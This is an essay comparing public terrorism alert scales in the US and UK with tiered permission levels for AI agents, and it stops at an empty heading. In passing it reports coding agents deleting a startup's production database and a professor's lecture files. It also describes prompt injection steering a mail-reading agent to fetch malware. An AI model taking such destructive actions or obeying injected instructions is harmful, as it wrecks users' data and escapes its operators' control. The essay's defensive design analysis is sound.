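# What graded public alert systems teach about tiered permission levels for AI agents

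## Alert levels and agent permissions

A graded alert scale is a short list of alert levels, ordered by increasing danger or caution. An authority publishes the current level and raises or lowers it as conditions change. Governments have used such scales for decades to warn of terrorism, volcanoes, avalanches, storms and attacks on computer networks. The scale saves work for the people who rely on it. For example, a skier who sees an avalanche rating of four out of five can stay off steep slopes without first digging a pit to study the snow.

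Companies that build AI agents have arrived at something similar. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent works in a cycle. The surrounding software passes a request to the model, the model picks an action such as a database query, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for its next choice. An agent's wrong choice can therefore change a file immediately, while a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody believes it.

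### Why permissions have grades

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to tidy its customer records. Reading the customer file changes nothing, although it may expose private details. If the agent edits the file, someone can usually restore an old version. Deleting the database that holds all the records could close the firm for a day or for good. It would be odd to require the same check for all three actions, and most designs don't. Under the defaults in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the company's coding agent reads files without asking but needs a person's approval to edit one or run a command.

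Real accidents show why the line falls roughly there. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that writes software for car rental firms, together with the backups. It took a single call to the cloud provider, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked only for help with renumbering pages when an agent deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files from Dropbox. Baude's request was trivial, so checking the request without checking the agent's actions would have missed the danger. He fared better than PocketOS mostly because a copy of his files survived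 out of the agent's reach.

An agent's permission level determines what it may do without approval, and a higher level means more freedom. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant agent, argues that requiring approval for every tool call would make the agent unusable. The assistant instead runs its internal tools, such as memory lookup, without asking, and needs consent each time a tool reaches outside the assistant's workspace. Security agencies are more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate, which wrote guidance on agents jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security agencies, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them unrestricted access.

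### Threat, response and permission

Public alert schemes mix two kinds of information that need separate names: how likely or how severe the danger is (the threat level) and which protective measures are in force (the response level).

Britain publishes separate scales for threat and response. ProtectUK's *Threat Levels*, a page of police advice for businesses and venues, matches five national terrorism threat levels to three response levels for individual sites. Low and Moderate threat both go with Normal measures, Substantial and Severe with Heightened ones, and Critical with Exceptional ones. A rise from Substantial to Severe therefore does not change the matching response level, although a site may still do more if it judges itself vulnerable. ProtectUK also asks sites to keep their specific measures out of public view so that attackers cannot learn them. As a result, most citizens hear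 about the danger but little about the response.

A permission level is similar to a response level in that both set what happens next rather than describe the danger. But the scales run in opposite directions, since a higher response level brings stricter measures and a higher permission level gives the agent more freedom. This makes mistakes more likely, because an engineer who tells a colleague to "set it to high" during an attack could mean the strictest setting or the loosest.

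| Scale | What it states | On a calm day | On a dangerous day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat level | How likely or severe the danger is | Low | High |
| Response level | Which protective measures are in force | Low: routine checks | High: maximum security |
| Permission level | What an agent may do without approval | High: edits files and runs commands freely | Low: reads files, asks before anything else |

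Raising the alert level therefore reduces an agent's permissions, and lowering it expands them again. A product that has only permission levels contains no estimate of the danger, so a person or other software has to supply one before the level can follow it.

### Three kinds of agent tier

Writers on agents use "level" to mean at least three different things, and the numbers differ between authors.

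Autonomy tiers grade how much an agent does without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five tiers by the user's role, from least to most autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the level as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before each step still has low autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in a review procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what the agent can do, which sets the highest level it can be given. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level. If it is not, they move the agent down, if necessary to the lowest level, where it acts only when a person calls it. If the risk is unacceptable even there, they send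 the agent back for redesign.

Some autonomy scales don't separate what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Su and colleagues' five levels rise as agents gain memory, planning and the ability to reflect on past failures, so their scale mostly measures capability. A manager who reads that a product is "Level 3" learns little without knowing which scale is being used. For Su and colleagues, a Level 3 agent plans and acts in a closed loop. For Feng and colleagues, it does most of the work and consults its user along the way. For Zheng and colleagues, it acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo its actions or some other safeguard.

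Action tiers grade each action rather than the agent. The customer records example used them, as does the Australian Signals Directorate, which tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The Directorate calls for a person to approve system resets and the deletion of critical records, and says the system's designers and operators, not the agent, should decide when to require approval. Autonomy tiers and action tiers can rate the same system in opposite ways. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only call a calculator, so it has high autonomy and could do very little damage.

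Threat-driven tiers are the counterpart of a public alert scale because they change with current conditions. For example, an attacker can use prompt injection, which means putting hostile instructions in a message, to get an agent that reads a company's incoming mail to download malware. If the security team learns on Tuesday that such messages are circulating, opening an attachment is more dangerous than it was on Monday, even though the agent and the action are the same. An autonomy tier assigned at a spring review will not reflect this change, and neither will a fixed list of risky actions.

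Several authors call for tiers of this kind. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, an agent should keep its access rights only while measures of trust in it remain high enough. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that cut an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. It illustrates the danger of static permissions with a procurement agent whose access nobody reviews after launch. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and starts approving payments without setting off an alarm.

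Worked-out designs are scarcer than recommendations. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, found none in the related work they reviewed that specified how a running agent should move between graded levels of authority as its condition changes. Their own policy has six levels and computes a readiness score at regular intervals:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

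Each input lies between 0 and 1. If the score falls by more than 0.10 from one reading to the next, the agent drops immediately to the level that the new score supports, unless it is already lower. To climb one level, it needs three readings in a row that clear the next threshold by at least 0.05. The agent therefore loses authority faster than it can regain it, which is also how a cautious official might run a public alert. But Shihab and colleagues tested the rule only in simulation, and their levels carry no actual permissions, so no user lost work when the level dropped. The study can therefore measure how fast such a rule reacts, but not whether people would put up with it.

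That gap is the reason for looking at public alert schemes, since people have lived under their raised levels for decades. A threat-driven system still needs autonomy tiers and action tiers, because those are what it tightens. It can move the agent down an autonomy scale, so that a user who was only observing must now approve. It can also redraw the line between actions, so that edits that used to go through freely need consent. If deleting critical records requires a person's approval even at the lowest alert level, a raised alert adds nothing there unless it forbids the deletion outright. The alert matters most for actions that are reasonable in quiet times but unwise in dangerous ones, such as sending messages outside the company.

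### Four questions and a test of success

Four questions can be put to any such scheme, whether it warns hikers about a volcano or restricts a coding agent.

Zheng and colleagues argue for a small number of levels with clear meanings, because reviewers from law and risk departments will apply a complicated scale inconsistently or ignore it. They settled on five, but allow that other organisations may want a different number. Britain pairs five threat levels with three response levels, which raises the harder question of whether a level is worth having if nobody does anything different on reaching it.

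An alert level can stay in place after the reason for it has gone. Officials who lower an alert too early will get the blame for whatever follows, while the burden of lowering it too late is spread thinly over everyone else. An administrator who has restricted a company's agents after a scare faces the same lopsided incentive.

People may respond to a public alert as the system's designers hoped, do nothing, or do something worse, such as driving into a storm to collect a relative. With AI agents, the best-known bad response is approval fatigue, the habit of approving an agent's requests without reading them. Stricter permission levels can make this habit worse because they usually produce more requests.

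An alert level may come down when the alert expires on a set date, when a measurement has stayed normal for a fixed time, or only on an official's judgement. Some schemes have detailed rules for raising the level and almost none for lowering it.

For this comparison, an alert scheme worked if people took the action its designers intended and accepted the burden of doing so, and the level later came down. An agency that is right about the danger still fails if nobody acts. A false alarm is not a failure in itself, provided that people thought the precaution reasonable and would take it again. For agents, the people in question are the users and administrators, and the burden is acceptable if it does not drive them to switch the restrictions off.

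The last part of the test is the easiest to leave out, but people learn nothing new from an alert level that never comes down. The standard example is the five-colour terrorism scale that the United States used from 2002 to 2011. The same problem applies to agents. If an agent's permissions stay tight for a year, its users just have a less useful agent, and the administrator has little left to tighten when the next threat arrives.

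The test is hard to apply to real cases. When an alert goes up and no attack follows, the precautions may have deterred the attackers, or there may never have been a plot. Volcanoes and avalanches provide better evidence because a warning can't deter them. What people did after a warning deserves more weight than what would have happened without it, because it is easier to establish.

### The main reason for doubting the comparison

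A public alert can only recommend action. When the British threat level rose to Severe, ProtectUK advised businesses to review their security plans and to "consider" additional measures. The British government's *advice for security managers during a heightened threat level* leaves each site to make its own risk assessment and choose its own precautions. Before a concert hall changes its security, a manager has to hear the news, believe it, work out what it means for the building and find money for guards, and the scheme can fail at any of these steps.

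An agent's software can enforce a restriction without persuading the agent that the danger is real. Anthropic's documentation states that the program around the model, not the model itself, enforces the permission rules, so instructions to the model cannot change what the program allows. If a user adds a rule during a task, it applies from the agent's next tool call, and earlier false alarms will not lead the agent to ignore it. On this view, most of what went wrong with public alerts, including lost credibility and ignored warnings, is a problem of human audiences that software designers do not have. This is a serious reason to doubt that the lessons of public alerts apply to agents, but people still choose the agent's level, answer its requests and decide whether to leave the restrictions on.

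## The United States colour-coded terrorism alert

From March 2002 to April 2011, the United States government used the colour-coded Homeland Security Advisory System to tell the public how great the threat of terrorism was. The system bound federal agencies, but the government could not make cities, states or most companies act when the colour changed, so beyond those agencies the alert could work only if people believed it.

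### Five levels without criteria

In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government issued several warnings of further attacks, which people complained were too general to use. Tom Ridge, then director of the White House Office of Homeland Security, promised a standard scale that December. He announced it on 12 March 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2005).

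The levels were Low (green), Guarded (blue), Elevated (yellow), High (orange) and Severe (red). Their definitions added almost nothing to the names. In the list published by OODA Loop, a security news site, Guarded means "general risk", Elevated "significant risk", High "high risk" and Severe "severe risk".

The presidential directive behind the scheme gave no criteria for choosing between the alert levels. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) contrasts it with a federal plan of January 2001 that described what kind of intelligence would trigger each level. The directive also combined the probability of an attack and its gravity in a single rating, so a police chief who saw orange could not tell whether a small attack was likely or a catastrophic one was merely possible. The American Psychological Association objected to this in April 2002 and called for separate ratings.

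The designers planned to settle the responses to each threat level later. An official who worked on the scheme told Shapiro and Cohen that agencies and local governments were supposed to spend twelve months working them out. The Homeland Security Council, a committee of the president and senior officials, would then choose the level that triggered the measures it wanted. But the agencies had more pressing work and never wrote the protocols, so the threat levels had no agreed responses attached to them.

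### The record from 2002 to 2011

The government raised the level to orange eight times, first for the whole country and later for single industries.

| Raised to orange | Lowered to yellow | Days | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | 24 September 2002 | 14 | Whole country |
| 7 February 2003 | 27 February 2003 | 20 | Whole country |
| 17 March 2003 | 16 April 2003 | 30 | Whole country |
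| 20 May 2003 | 30 May 2003 | 10 | Whole country |
| 21 December 2003 | 9 January 2004 | 19 | Whole country |
| 1 August 2004 | 10 November 2004 | 101 | Financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington |
| 7 July 2005 | 12 August 2005 | 36 | Mass transit |
| 10 August 2006 | Not before abolition | Over 1,700 | Commercial aviation |

Every national alert ended within 30 days, but the level never went below yellow, according to a fact sheet from the television station KVIA. The common complaint that the level never came down is therefore only partly right. Green and blue went unused for nine years. Red applied once, for three days in August 2006, to flights from Britain after police there broke up a plot. For most Americans, only two of the five levels were ever in use.

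When officials lowered the alert level, they often said it was because the anniversary of the 2001 attacks had passed or the holidays were over. In November 2004, they instead said that financial firms now had permanent protective measures that had not existed in August, so the alert was no longer needed to keep security in place.

Airlines also acquired permanent measures, including the restrictions on liquids in hand luggage, but their alert level stayed high. On 2 November 2010 the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) page still listed all domestic and international flights at orange. Aviation is the part of the record that most resembles an agent's software, because federal officials could order airport screening directly. Passengers had to surrender their water bottles whether or not they believed in the threat. Shapiro and Cohen doubt that the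 colour had any effect apart from those orders. The power to enforce the measures did not lower the alert level.

It is hard to say whether any of the alerts stopped an attack. The White House mentioned disrupted operations among its reasons for ending the first alert, so Shapiro and Cohen slightly overstate the case when they write that none of the alerts ended because police had broken up a terrorist cell. Only the August 2004 alert was publicly linked to later arrests, of a cell in London, and there is no evidence that the alert led to them.

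### Why cities stopped responding

Shapiro and Cohen begin by noting that extra guards and police overtime are expensive, and that the federal government could not order anyone to pay for them. A mayor or factory owner would therefore act only if the expected loss from staying unprotected seemed greater than the cost of protection. The government could raise their estimate of that loss by sharing its intelligence, or by earning enough trust that they would believe a warning without seeing the intelligence.

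They use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, to show what confidence does:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) / P(alert)

The term on the bottom, the overall chance of an alert, includes false alarms:

P(alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) + P(alert | no attack) × P(no attack)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a police chief thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack in any given month. She believes the government would issue an alert before 90% of attacks and in 5% of months with no attack. An alert then raises her estimate of the chance of an attack from 1% to about 15%. After several alerts with no attack, she decides that the government issues alerts in 30% of months with no attack. The next alert raises her estimate from 1% to only about 3%.

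She also has to ask whether the attack would hit her city. In the simplest version of the argument, she divides the probability of an attack by the number of places under alert. If 1,000 equally likely targets share a 15% risk, each faces a risk of about 0.015%. A stadium that would lose $100 million in an attack should then spend no more than about $15,000 on extra protection. If the alert names only ten targets, that limit rises to about $1.5 million.

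This leads to what Shapiro and Cohen call a paradox. Even a successful alert makes the next one less believable, because an attack that the alert prevented looks to an outsider exactly like a false alarm. Officials could publicise their successes, but politicians have reason to claim success whether or not an alert worked. Sharing the intelligence may expose an informant, and places that the warning leaves out may relax just as the attackers look for an easier target. Shapiro and Cohen therefore prefer relying on confidence to disclosing intelligence, and they fault the scheme for having no way to rebuild confidence once it fell.

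Strong evidence suggests that the government shared too little information. The advisory issued with the May 2003 alert listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, trains, bridges, tunnels and banks as possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. A survey for the Gilmore Commission, a congressional advisory panel on terrorism, found that 60 to 80% of state and local organisations wanted more specific information about the type, place and time of the threat. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that even federal agencies could not work out which protective measures to take. In two national exercises, in 2003 and 2005, participants were unsure what agencies should do at the red level.

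Officials also gave people reasons to distrust the colour. In February 2003, according to Shapiro and Cohen, the administration lowered the level to yellow so that it could raise it when the Iraq war began without going to red. It returned the level to orange 18 days later. That September the department promised to raise the level only on detailed, credible evidence of an imminent attack in the United States. But it raised the level for mass transit after the London bombings of July 2005, even though its secretary, Michael Chertoff, said there was no such evidence.

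In one poll in August 2004, 38% of likely voters believed that the alerts might be used for political reasons, and in another that month, about 40% of the public thought that increases in the level were at least partly political. Both polls were taken within days of a new alert and three months before a presidential election, when suspicion was probably at its height. Even so, an alert is a weak basis for asking a city to pay overtime if two-fifths of the public suspect that it is an election tactic.

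Distrust explains less about the general public than Shapiro and Cohen suggest. In polls from 2003, before the worst of the political accusations, 73% of respondents could name the current level and 57% thought the system provided useful information. Only 9% had changed their daily routine, perhaps because nobody had given them anything to do. Over the 2003 holidays, the government raised the level to orange and told the public to travel as planned. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (Schneier on Security, 2009) that a vague alert is ineffective if it leaves people with no action to take.

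The argument fits local officials better, because they acted at first and then stopped. Phoenix put its police on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, and did nothing so drastic for the later ones. Utah raised its own alert level the first time, but left it at yellow for later alerts because it lacked specific information. These are anecdotes, and cost could explain some of them as well as disbelief does. The federal government reimbursed only some cities, and only in part, so a police department might have believed the fourth alert but been unable to afford a response.

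### Measures agreed in advance

Shapiro and Cohen proposed that the department negotiate with states, cities and companies, before any crisis, over what each would do. A colour alone would call for inexpensive precautions that help in any emergency, such as updating colleagues' phone numbers. More expensive measures, such as escorting shipments of hazardous materials or doubling the guard at certain factories, would be on a separate list. The Homeland Security Council could then order a coloured alert plus specific measures from that list for one region.

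The same negotiations would set the evidence needed to justify each measure, with more expensive measures requiring stronger evidence. A plant manager ordered to double the guard could then infer how serious the intelligence was without seeing it. Shapiro and Cohen base this proposal on psychological research into procedural fairness. People who cannot judge whether an authority deserves trust comply more readily if they think it decides by a fair procedure.

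Negotiation would also expose conflicting plans. One major city intended to evacuate into a neighbouring state after a radiological attack but had not told that state, which planned to close its highways under a red alert.

France and Spain already published which response plan was in force, with set actions at each level, although their national governments did not have to bargain for compliance. Nobody has tried the American version, and there is good reason to be wary of it because the 2002 design also relied on agencies to write down their measures, and they never did. Shapiro and Cohen would make participation a condition of federal grants and start with the 46 most threatened urban areas. Their plan would not remove the paradox, and they concede that the talks would be expensive and would reveal something about what triggers an alert.

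### Evidence that some institutions responded

Shapiro and Cohen say that nobody they spoke to thought the scheme effective. The economists Klick and Tabarrok provide the best evidence against such a sweeping verdict in *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (2005), a study of whether more police means less crime. This is difficult to measure because cities with a lot of crime also hire a lot of police. Terrorism alerts offered a way round the problem because they put more officers on the streets of Washington for reasons unrelated to local crime.

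The data covered 506 days, from 12 March 2002 to 30 July 2003, and 55,882 crimes, or about 110 a day. The alert level rose to orange four times in that period. After adjusting for the day of the week, Klick and Tabarrok found about seven fewer crimes a day under orange than under yellow, a drop of 6.6%. The fall was largest in the police district that contains the White House, Congress and the National Mall, where crime dropped by 2.6 a day from an average of 17.1, or about 15%. In each of the other six districts it fell by about 0.6 a day, too little to rule out chance.

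The kinds of crime that fell also fit the explanation. Thefts of cars and from cars fell by 43% in the Mall district, while violent crime did not change. Patrols and street cameras should deter a car thief more than someone attacking a relative at home. Klick and Tabarrok also checked whether crime fell because tourists stayed away, leaving thieves with fewer victims. Midday Metro ridership fell only from 116,000 to 113,000. Burglary, which has little to do with tourists, fell by about 15%, although that result is less certain.

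The study doesn't include the number of extra officers deployed, because the police would not disclose it. A news release confirmed additional patrols and cameras. Unofficially, Klick and Tabarrok heard that the department replaced three eight-hour shifts with two twelve-hour ones, which would put 50% more officers on the street at any moment. They also used shorter periods for the first two alerts than the official ones, so they counted about two weeks of orange alert as ordinary days. If the extra patrols were out on those days too, the true effect was larger than they measured.

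So at least one police force took costly action when the colour changed, but it was also the force most likely to do so. Washington is full of obvious targets, so its police chief could assume that the city faced a much larger share of the national risk than a chief in Utah could. The department also had a set routine for high alerts, including a joint command centre. The data end in July 2003, before much of the damage to the scheme's reputation.

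A task force that reviewed the scheme for the Department of Homeland Security in 2009 judged its effect on institutions more favourably than Shapiro and Cohen did. Thousands of state and local agencies, police forces, fire departments and companies had written plans for the different levels. The task force called this detailed planning the scheme's "significant success", according to the main conclusions published on Security Debrief, a homeland security website. It judged communication with the public to be poor, and found public indifference at best and a disturbing lack of public confidence at worst.

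The members based their praise on their own experience and on testimony, including from Ridge and Chertoff, who had run the scheme. Several members came from the police forces and governments whose plans they praised, and others had worked for the department. But the two accounts are compatible, because a fire department can find a plan for orange useful and still ignore most orange alerts. Shapiro and Cohen themselves credit the scheme with giving officials a common language for their plans.

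### Three levels and a 15-day limit

The task force's main complaint was that the alert level went up more easily than it came down, and it said that "the escalators need to run both ways". It recommended reducing the five levels to three and making Guarded the new baseline. The country would always be on guard to some degree and no official would ever declare Low, so the lowest level needed to be one the country could reach.

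Any raised level would return to Guarded within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. Officials would no longer need courage to lower an alert, because it would come down if they did nothing. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records that William Webster, one of the two chairs, said the burden lay on those who wanted to keep the level raised. The other chair, Fran Townsend, was less definite, saying that members had discussed both an automatic return and a set of triggers for lowering the level.

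Under the rule, someone would have had to justify extending five of the seven alerts that ended, because they lasted longer than 15 days. Keeping aviation at orange until 2011 would have taken more than a hundred extensions of 15 days each. Officials might have signed them all as a matter of routine, because the rule forces a decision but doesn't ensure that anyone is prepared to refuse.

The task force also wanted alerts to name the region and industry at risk, to tell people what to do, and to end with a public account of what had happened to the threat. Such an account addresses the paradox because it might let people tell a prevented attack from a false alarm. The members split evenly over whether to keep the colours.

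By then the alert level conveyed so little that even a member of the department's own advisory council was unsure of it, and ordinary citizens could not be expected to keep track. At the meeting that member, Harold Schaitberger, said he believed that New York and Washington had been at a permanent orange since 2001. Webster replied that he thought most of the country was still at yellow.

### Notices that expire

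In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS), which was meant to give the public timely and detailed information about particular threats, according to APCO International's *National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*. The system has no permanent colour. The department publishes a notice when it has information to share, and each notice has an expiry date. Its *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), issued on 22 June 2025, was due to lapse at 11:59 pm on 22 September.

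An agency can keep issuing new notices even if each one has an expiry date, and the department did so repeatedly for several years. News Radio 690 KTSM's *Homeland Security Bulletin Warns Of 'Heightened Threat Environment'* (2022) covers one from June 2022. The June 2025 bulletin also described a "heightened threat environment", this time because of Iran. If every notice describes the threat as heightened, readers cannot tell what the normal level is, and they had the same problem when the colour-coded alert stayed permanently at yellow.

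The last notice in the series expired on 24 November 2023, and the department issued no other for almost 19 months, until the day after American forces attacked Iran in June 2025, as Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025) reports. The June 2025 bulletin expired in September as planned, as bulletins are supposed to.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran, but by the following day the department had issued no notice. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion article that urged the department to reissue the June 2025 bulletin, said a funding lapse had left the NTAS website without updates since 17 February. In mid-March Salon (2026) reported that NTAS still had no current advisories.

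Jao, Hesson and Bose (2026) reported on 7 March, in *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats*, that the White House had held back a bulletin meant for state and local police. An administration official told them the draft was badly written and offered too little insight, while the department said such reviews were normal. The administration did issue some bulletins about lone attackers and cyber attacks, but Talcott (2026), in *‘A lack of consistency’*, describes a continuing disagreement inside it over how to handle the warnings. On 29 April the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that there had been no NTAS bulletin in nearly a year, despite at least four violent extremist attacks since the war began. They had a political interest in saying so, but their account agrees with the press reports from March.

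When officials did nothing under the colour scheme, the alert level stayed high, but under NTAS the public gets no warning. People then cannot tell whether the danger has passed, the website has no staff or the White House is still editing an alert. A company that puts an expiry date on its agents' restrictions takes the same risk, because the agents will regain their permissions during an attack if the person who should renew the restrictions is away.

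Warnings continued later in 2026, although the press did not describe them as NTAS notices. ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) describes a September bulletin about foreign groups encouraging attacks. A department spokesperson called the threat environment "heightened" the same day. In November the department, the Transportation Security Administration and the FBI sent airlines a joint advisory after al-Qaeda praised a pilot's alleged attempt to crash a passenger jet. *Terrorism threats add to Americans' air travel concerns this holiday season* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the department also said there were no credible threats to American aviation. Under the old scheme, airlines would probably have been at orange already.

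## The United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels

Intelligence analysts at the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) set Britain's terrorism threat level, and ministers announce it. The government set up JTAC in June 2003 to bring together intelligence on Islamist terrorism. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) lists four things JTAC considers: the available intelligence, terrorists' capabilities, their intentions, and how soon they might act. Q Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work* adds that the analysts compare current activity with earlier attacks and with events in other countries. ProtectUK gives no weights for its four factors, so the level depends on the analysts' judgement.

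In *UK National Threat Level* (Jarvis, 2026), the security minister told the chair of a parliamentary committee that JTAC had made its latest assessment independently. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the intelligence is secret and the assurance comes from ministers. If this is true, a home secretary cannot do what the American administration did in February 2003, when it lowered the alert colour so that it could raise it again at the start of the Iraq war.

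JTAC sets the threat level but does not decide how anyone should respond to it. In September 2017 it raised the level to Critical after an attack at Parsons Green in London. The police then asked the defence secretary for soldiers to guard certain sites closed to the public, which freed armed officers to patrol streets and trains. The prime minister described the two decisions separately in a statement reproduced in MI5's *Threat level for Northern Ireland related terrorism in Northern Ireland reduced* (2024), which collects the domestic intelligence agency's notices back to 2014.

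### The lowering of May 2005

On 26 May 2005 JTAC lowered the national threat level. Six weeks later, on 7 July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's trains and a bus. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, read the secret assessments, questioned the people responsible for them, and published its findings in the *Report into the London Terrorist Attacks on 7 July 2005* (2006).

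The scale then had seven levels, and the government did not publish it. The levels, from least to most dangerous, were Negligible, Low, Moderate, Substantial, Severe General, Severe Defined and Critical. Both Severe levels meant an attack was likely, but Severe Defined meant analysts also knew something about the form it might take. Officials also numbered the levels, with 6 for Negligible and 1 for Critical, so a smaller number meant more danger.

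JTAC raised the level to Severe General in November 2003 because of credible intelligence about a plot, which the authorities then broke up. More plots came to light in 2004, and the level did not change. By November 2004 the analysts knew of no current credible plot, but they kept the level at Severe General because some investigations were at an early stage and they thought some of the suspects were probably planning something. They kept it there for the same reason at the quarterly review in February 2005.

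By May, investigators had followed up and discounted those leads. JTAC concluded that it could not justify Severe General without any sign of attack planning, and lowered the level to Substantial. The head of MI5 told the Committee that officials had also wrongly believed that the 2004 arrests had weakened the terrorists.

The Committee concluded that the decision was "not unreasonable" on the intelligence available at the time. It even suggested that Substantial might have been too high. The definition of Substantial required terrorists with both the ability and the current intention to attack, and JTAC had reported that it knew of no such group in Britain. The analysts had kept the level higher than their definitions supported because they were worried by activity that did not amount to a plot.

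The Committee also found that lowering the national level was unlikely to have affected the chances of preventing the attack. Each major industry had its own threat level, and security on the Underground depended on the one for land transport, which was already Substantial and did not change in May. The official in charge of transport security said that nobody had told the transport companies about the national change. London's police said that the change had made no material difference to how they deployed officers.

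The police had an obvious reason to say so after an attack they had failed to stop. The transport evidence is stronger because it concerns a recorded level and written guidance, neither of which changed. But the same evidence led the Committee to question the usefulness of a system whose levels could change "with little or no practical effect". An AI agent's designer faces the same choice about how closely permissions should follow the estimated danger. If one program estimates the danger and another sets the permissions, a mistaken "all clear" need not loosen them, but the estimate is useless to the company if the permissions never follow it.

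A second problem, which no set of levels could fix, was that the intelligence was incomplete. MI5 had about 800 main targets for investigation by July 2005, up from about 500 a year earlier, and could cover only some of them. A lack of intelligence about a plot was therefore weak evidence that no plot existed. JTAC's report had said that an attack might come without warning, but when the report leaked to the *New York Times* after the bombings, the press focused on its statement that no group had both the intent and the capability to attack. The Committee wanted the limits of the intelligence stated in a standard form alongside the level. The home secretary, Charles Clarke, replied that it was very hard to design a system that prompted people to act on intelligence they did not have.

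JTAC raised the level to Critical after the bombings, then lowered it to Severe General on 21 July, hours before a second group of bombers tried and failed to attack London. JTAC immediately raised the level again. When it eventually lowered the level, the authorities left the separate alert level for transport and buildings unchanged, according to The Independent's *Level of terrorist threat is lowered*. Twice in two months, JTAC had lowered the level shortly before an attack, and it still lowered the level again afterwards.

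### Five levels in public

The Committee found that the system confused officials as well as the public. Government buildings, for example, used a separate set of alert states called Black, Black Special, Amber and Red, and other sectors had their own. The Committee recommended a clearer system and more openness about the general level of threat. A government review was already under way, so the Committee was not solely responsible for the changes that followed.

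On 1 August 2006 the government began to publish the national level, on a five-level scale: Low, Moderate, Substantial, Severe and Critical. It dropped Negligible and merged the two kinds of Severe. Security professionals had welcomed the distinction between them in 2003, but the public would have learned from it only that the analysts knew something they could not share.

At first the published level covered only international terrorism. In July 2019 the government widened it to all terrorism except Northern Ireland-related terrorism within Northern Ireland, which has its own level. Professional Security reported that the government also reworded three definitions. Critical had meant that an attack was "expected imminently" and now means that one is "highly likely in the near future". Substantial now means "likely", and Low now means "highly unlikely". Severe still means "highly likely",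 and Moderate still means "possible but not likely".

### The record since 2006

The dates up to January 2010 come from a table on Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia, and most of the later dates come from MI5 and from Sky News' *How the UK's terror threat levels work* (2026). The short periods at Critical all interrupted longer periods at Severe, so they have their own column.

| Level | From | To | Length | Days at Critical |
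|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1 August 2006 | 20 July 2009 | About 3 years | 7 |
| Substantial | 20 July 2009 | 22 January 2010 | 6 months | 0 |
| Severe | 22 January 2010 | July 2011 | 18 months | 0 |
| Substantial | July 2011 | 29 August 2014 | Over 3 years | 0 |
| Severe | 29 August 2014 | November 2019 | Over 5 years | 6 |
| Substantial | November 2019 | November 2020 | 1 year | 0 |
| Severe | November 2020 | February 2021 | 3 months | 0 |
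| Substantial | February 2021 | November 2021 | 9 months | 0 |
| Severe | November 2021 | February 2022 | 3 months | 0 |
| Substantial | February 2022 | 30 April 2026 | Over 4 years | 0 |
| Severe | 30 April 2026 | Still in force on 18 November 2026 | Over 6 months | 0 |

Over the whole period, the level was Severe about 52% of the time, Substantial about 47% and Critical about 0.2%. It was never Moderate or Low. Q Radio's statement that the level has "mostly sat at severe" is therefore only just true, and it fits the early years much better than the recent ones. The level was Severe about 72% of the time up to November 2019 and about 15% of the time since then, even though it now covers more kinds of terrorism.

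JTAC has used Critical four times, for two to four days each time. The notices from 2017 suggest why these periods were so short. After the Manchester bombing that May, investigators thought that a wider group might be at large and about to strike again. Four days later the police had 11 suspects in custody, and JTAC returned to Severe. JTAC had raised the level because of a specific fear, and the police could find out whether it was justified. The government had also put soldiers on guard duty, and this burden gave officials a practical reason to end Critical.

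Severe has lasted much longer when it reflected a general worsening of the threat. JTAC raised the level to Severe in August 2014 without intelligence that an attack was imminent, and the level did not return to Substantial for more than five years. The two shortest periods at Severe lasted about three months each and followed particular attacks. The first followed attacks elsewhere in Europe in late 2020, according to the terrorism reinsurer Pool Re (2022), and the second followed the murder of the MP Sir David Amess and a bombing outside a Liverpool hospital in 2021. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but like the experience with Critical, they suggest that a rise with a definite cause is easier to reverse because analysts can tell when the cause has gone.

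### Stuck or accurate

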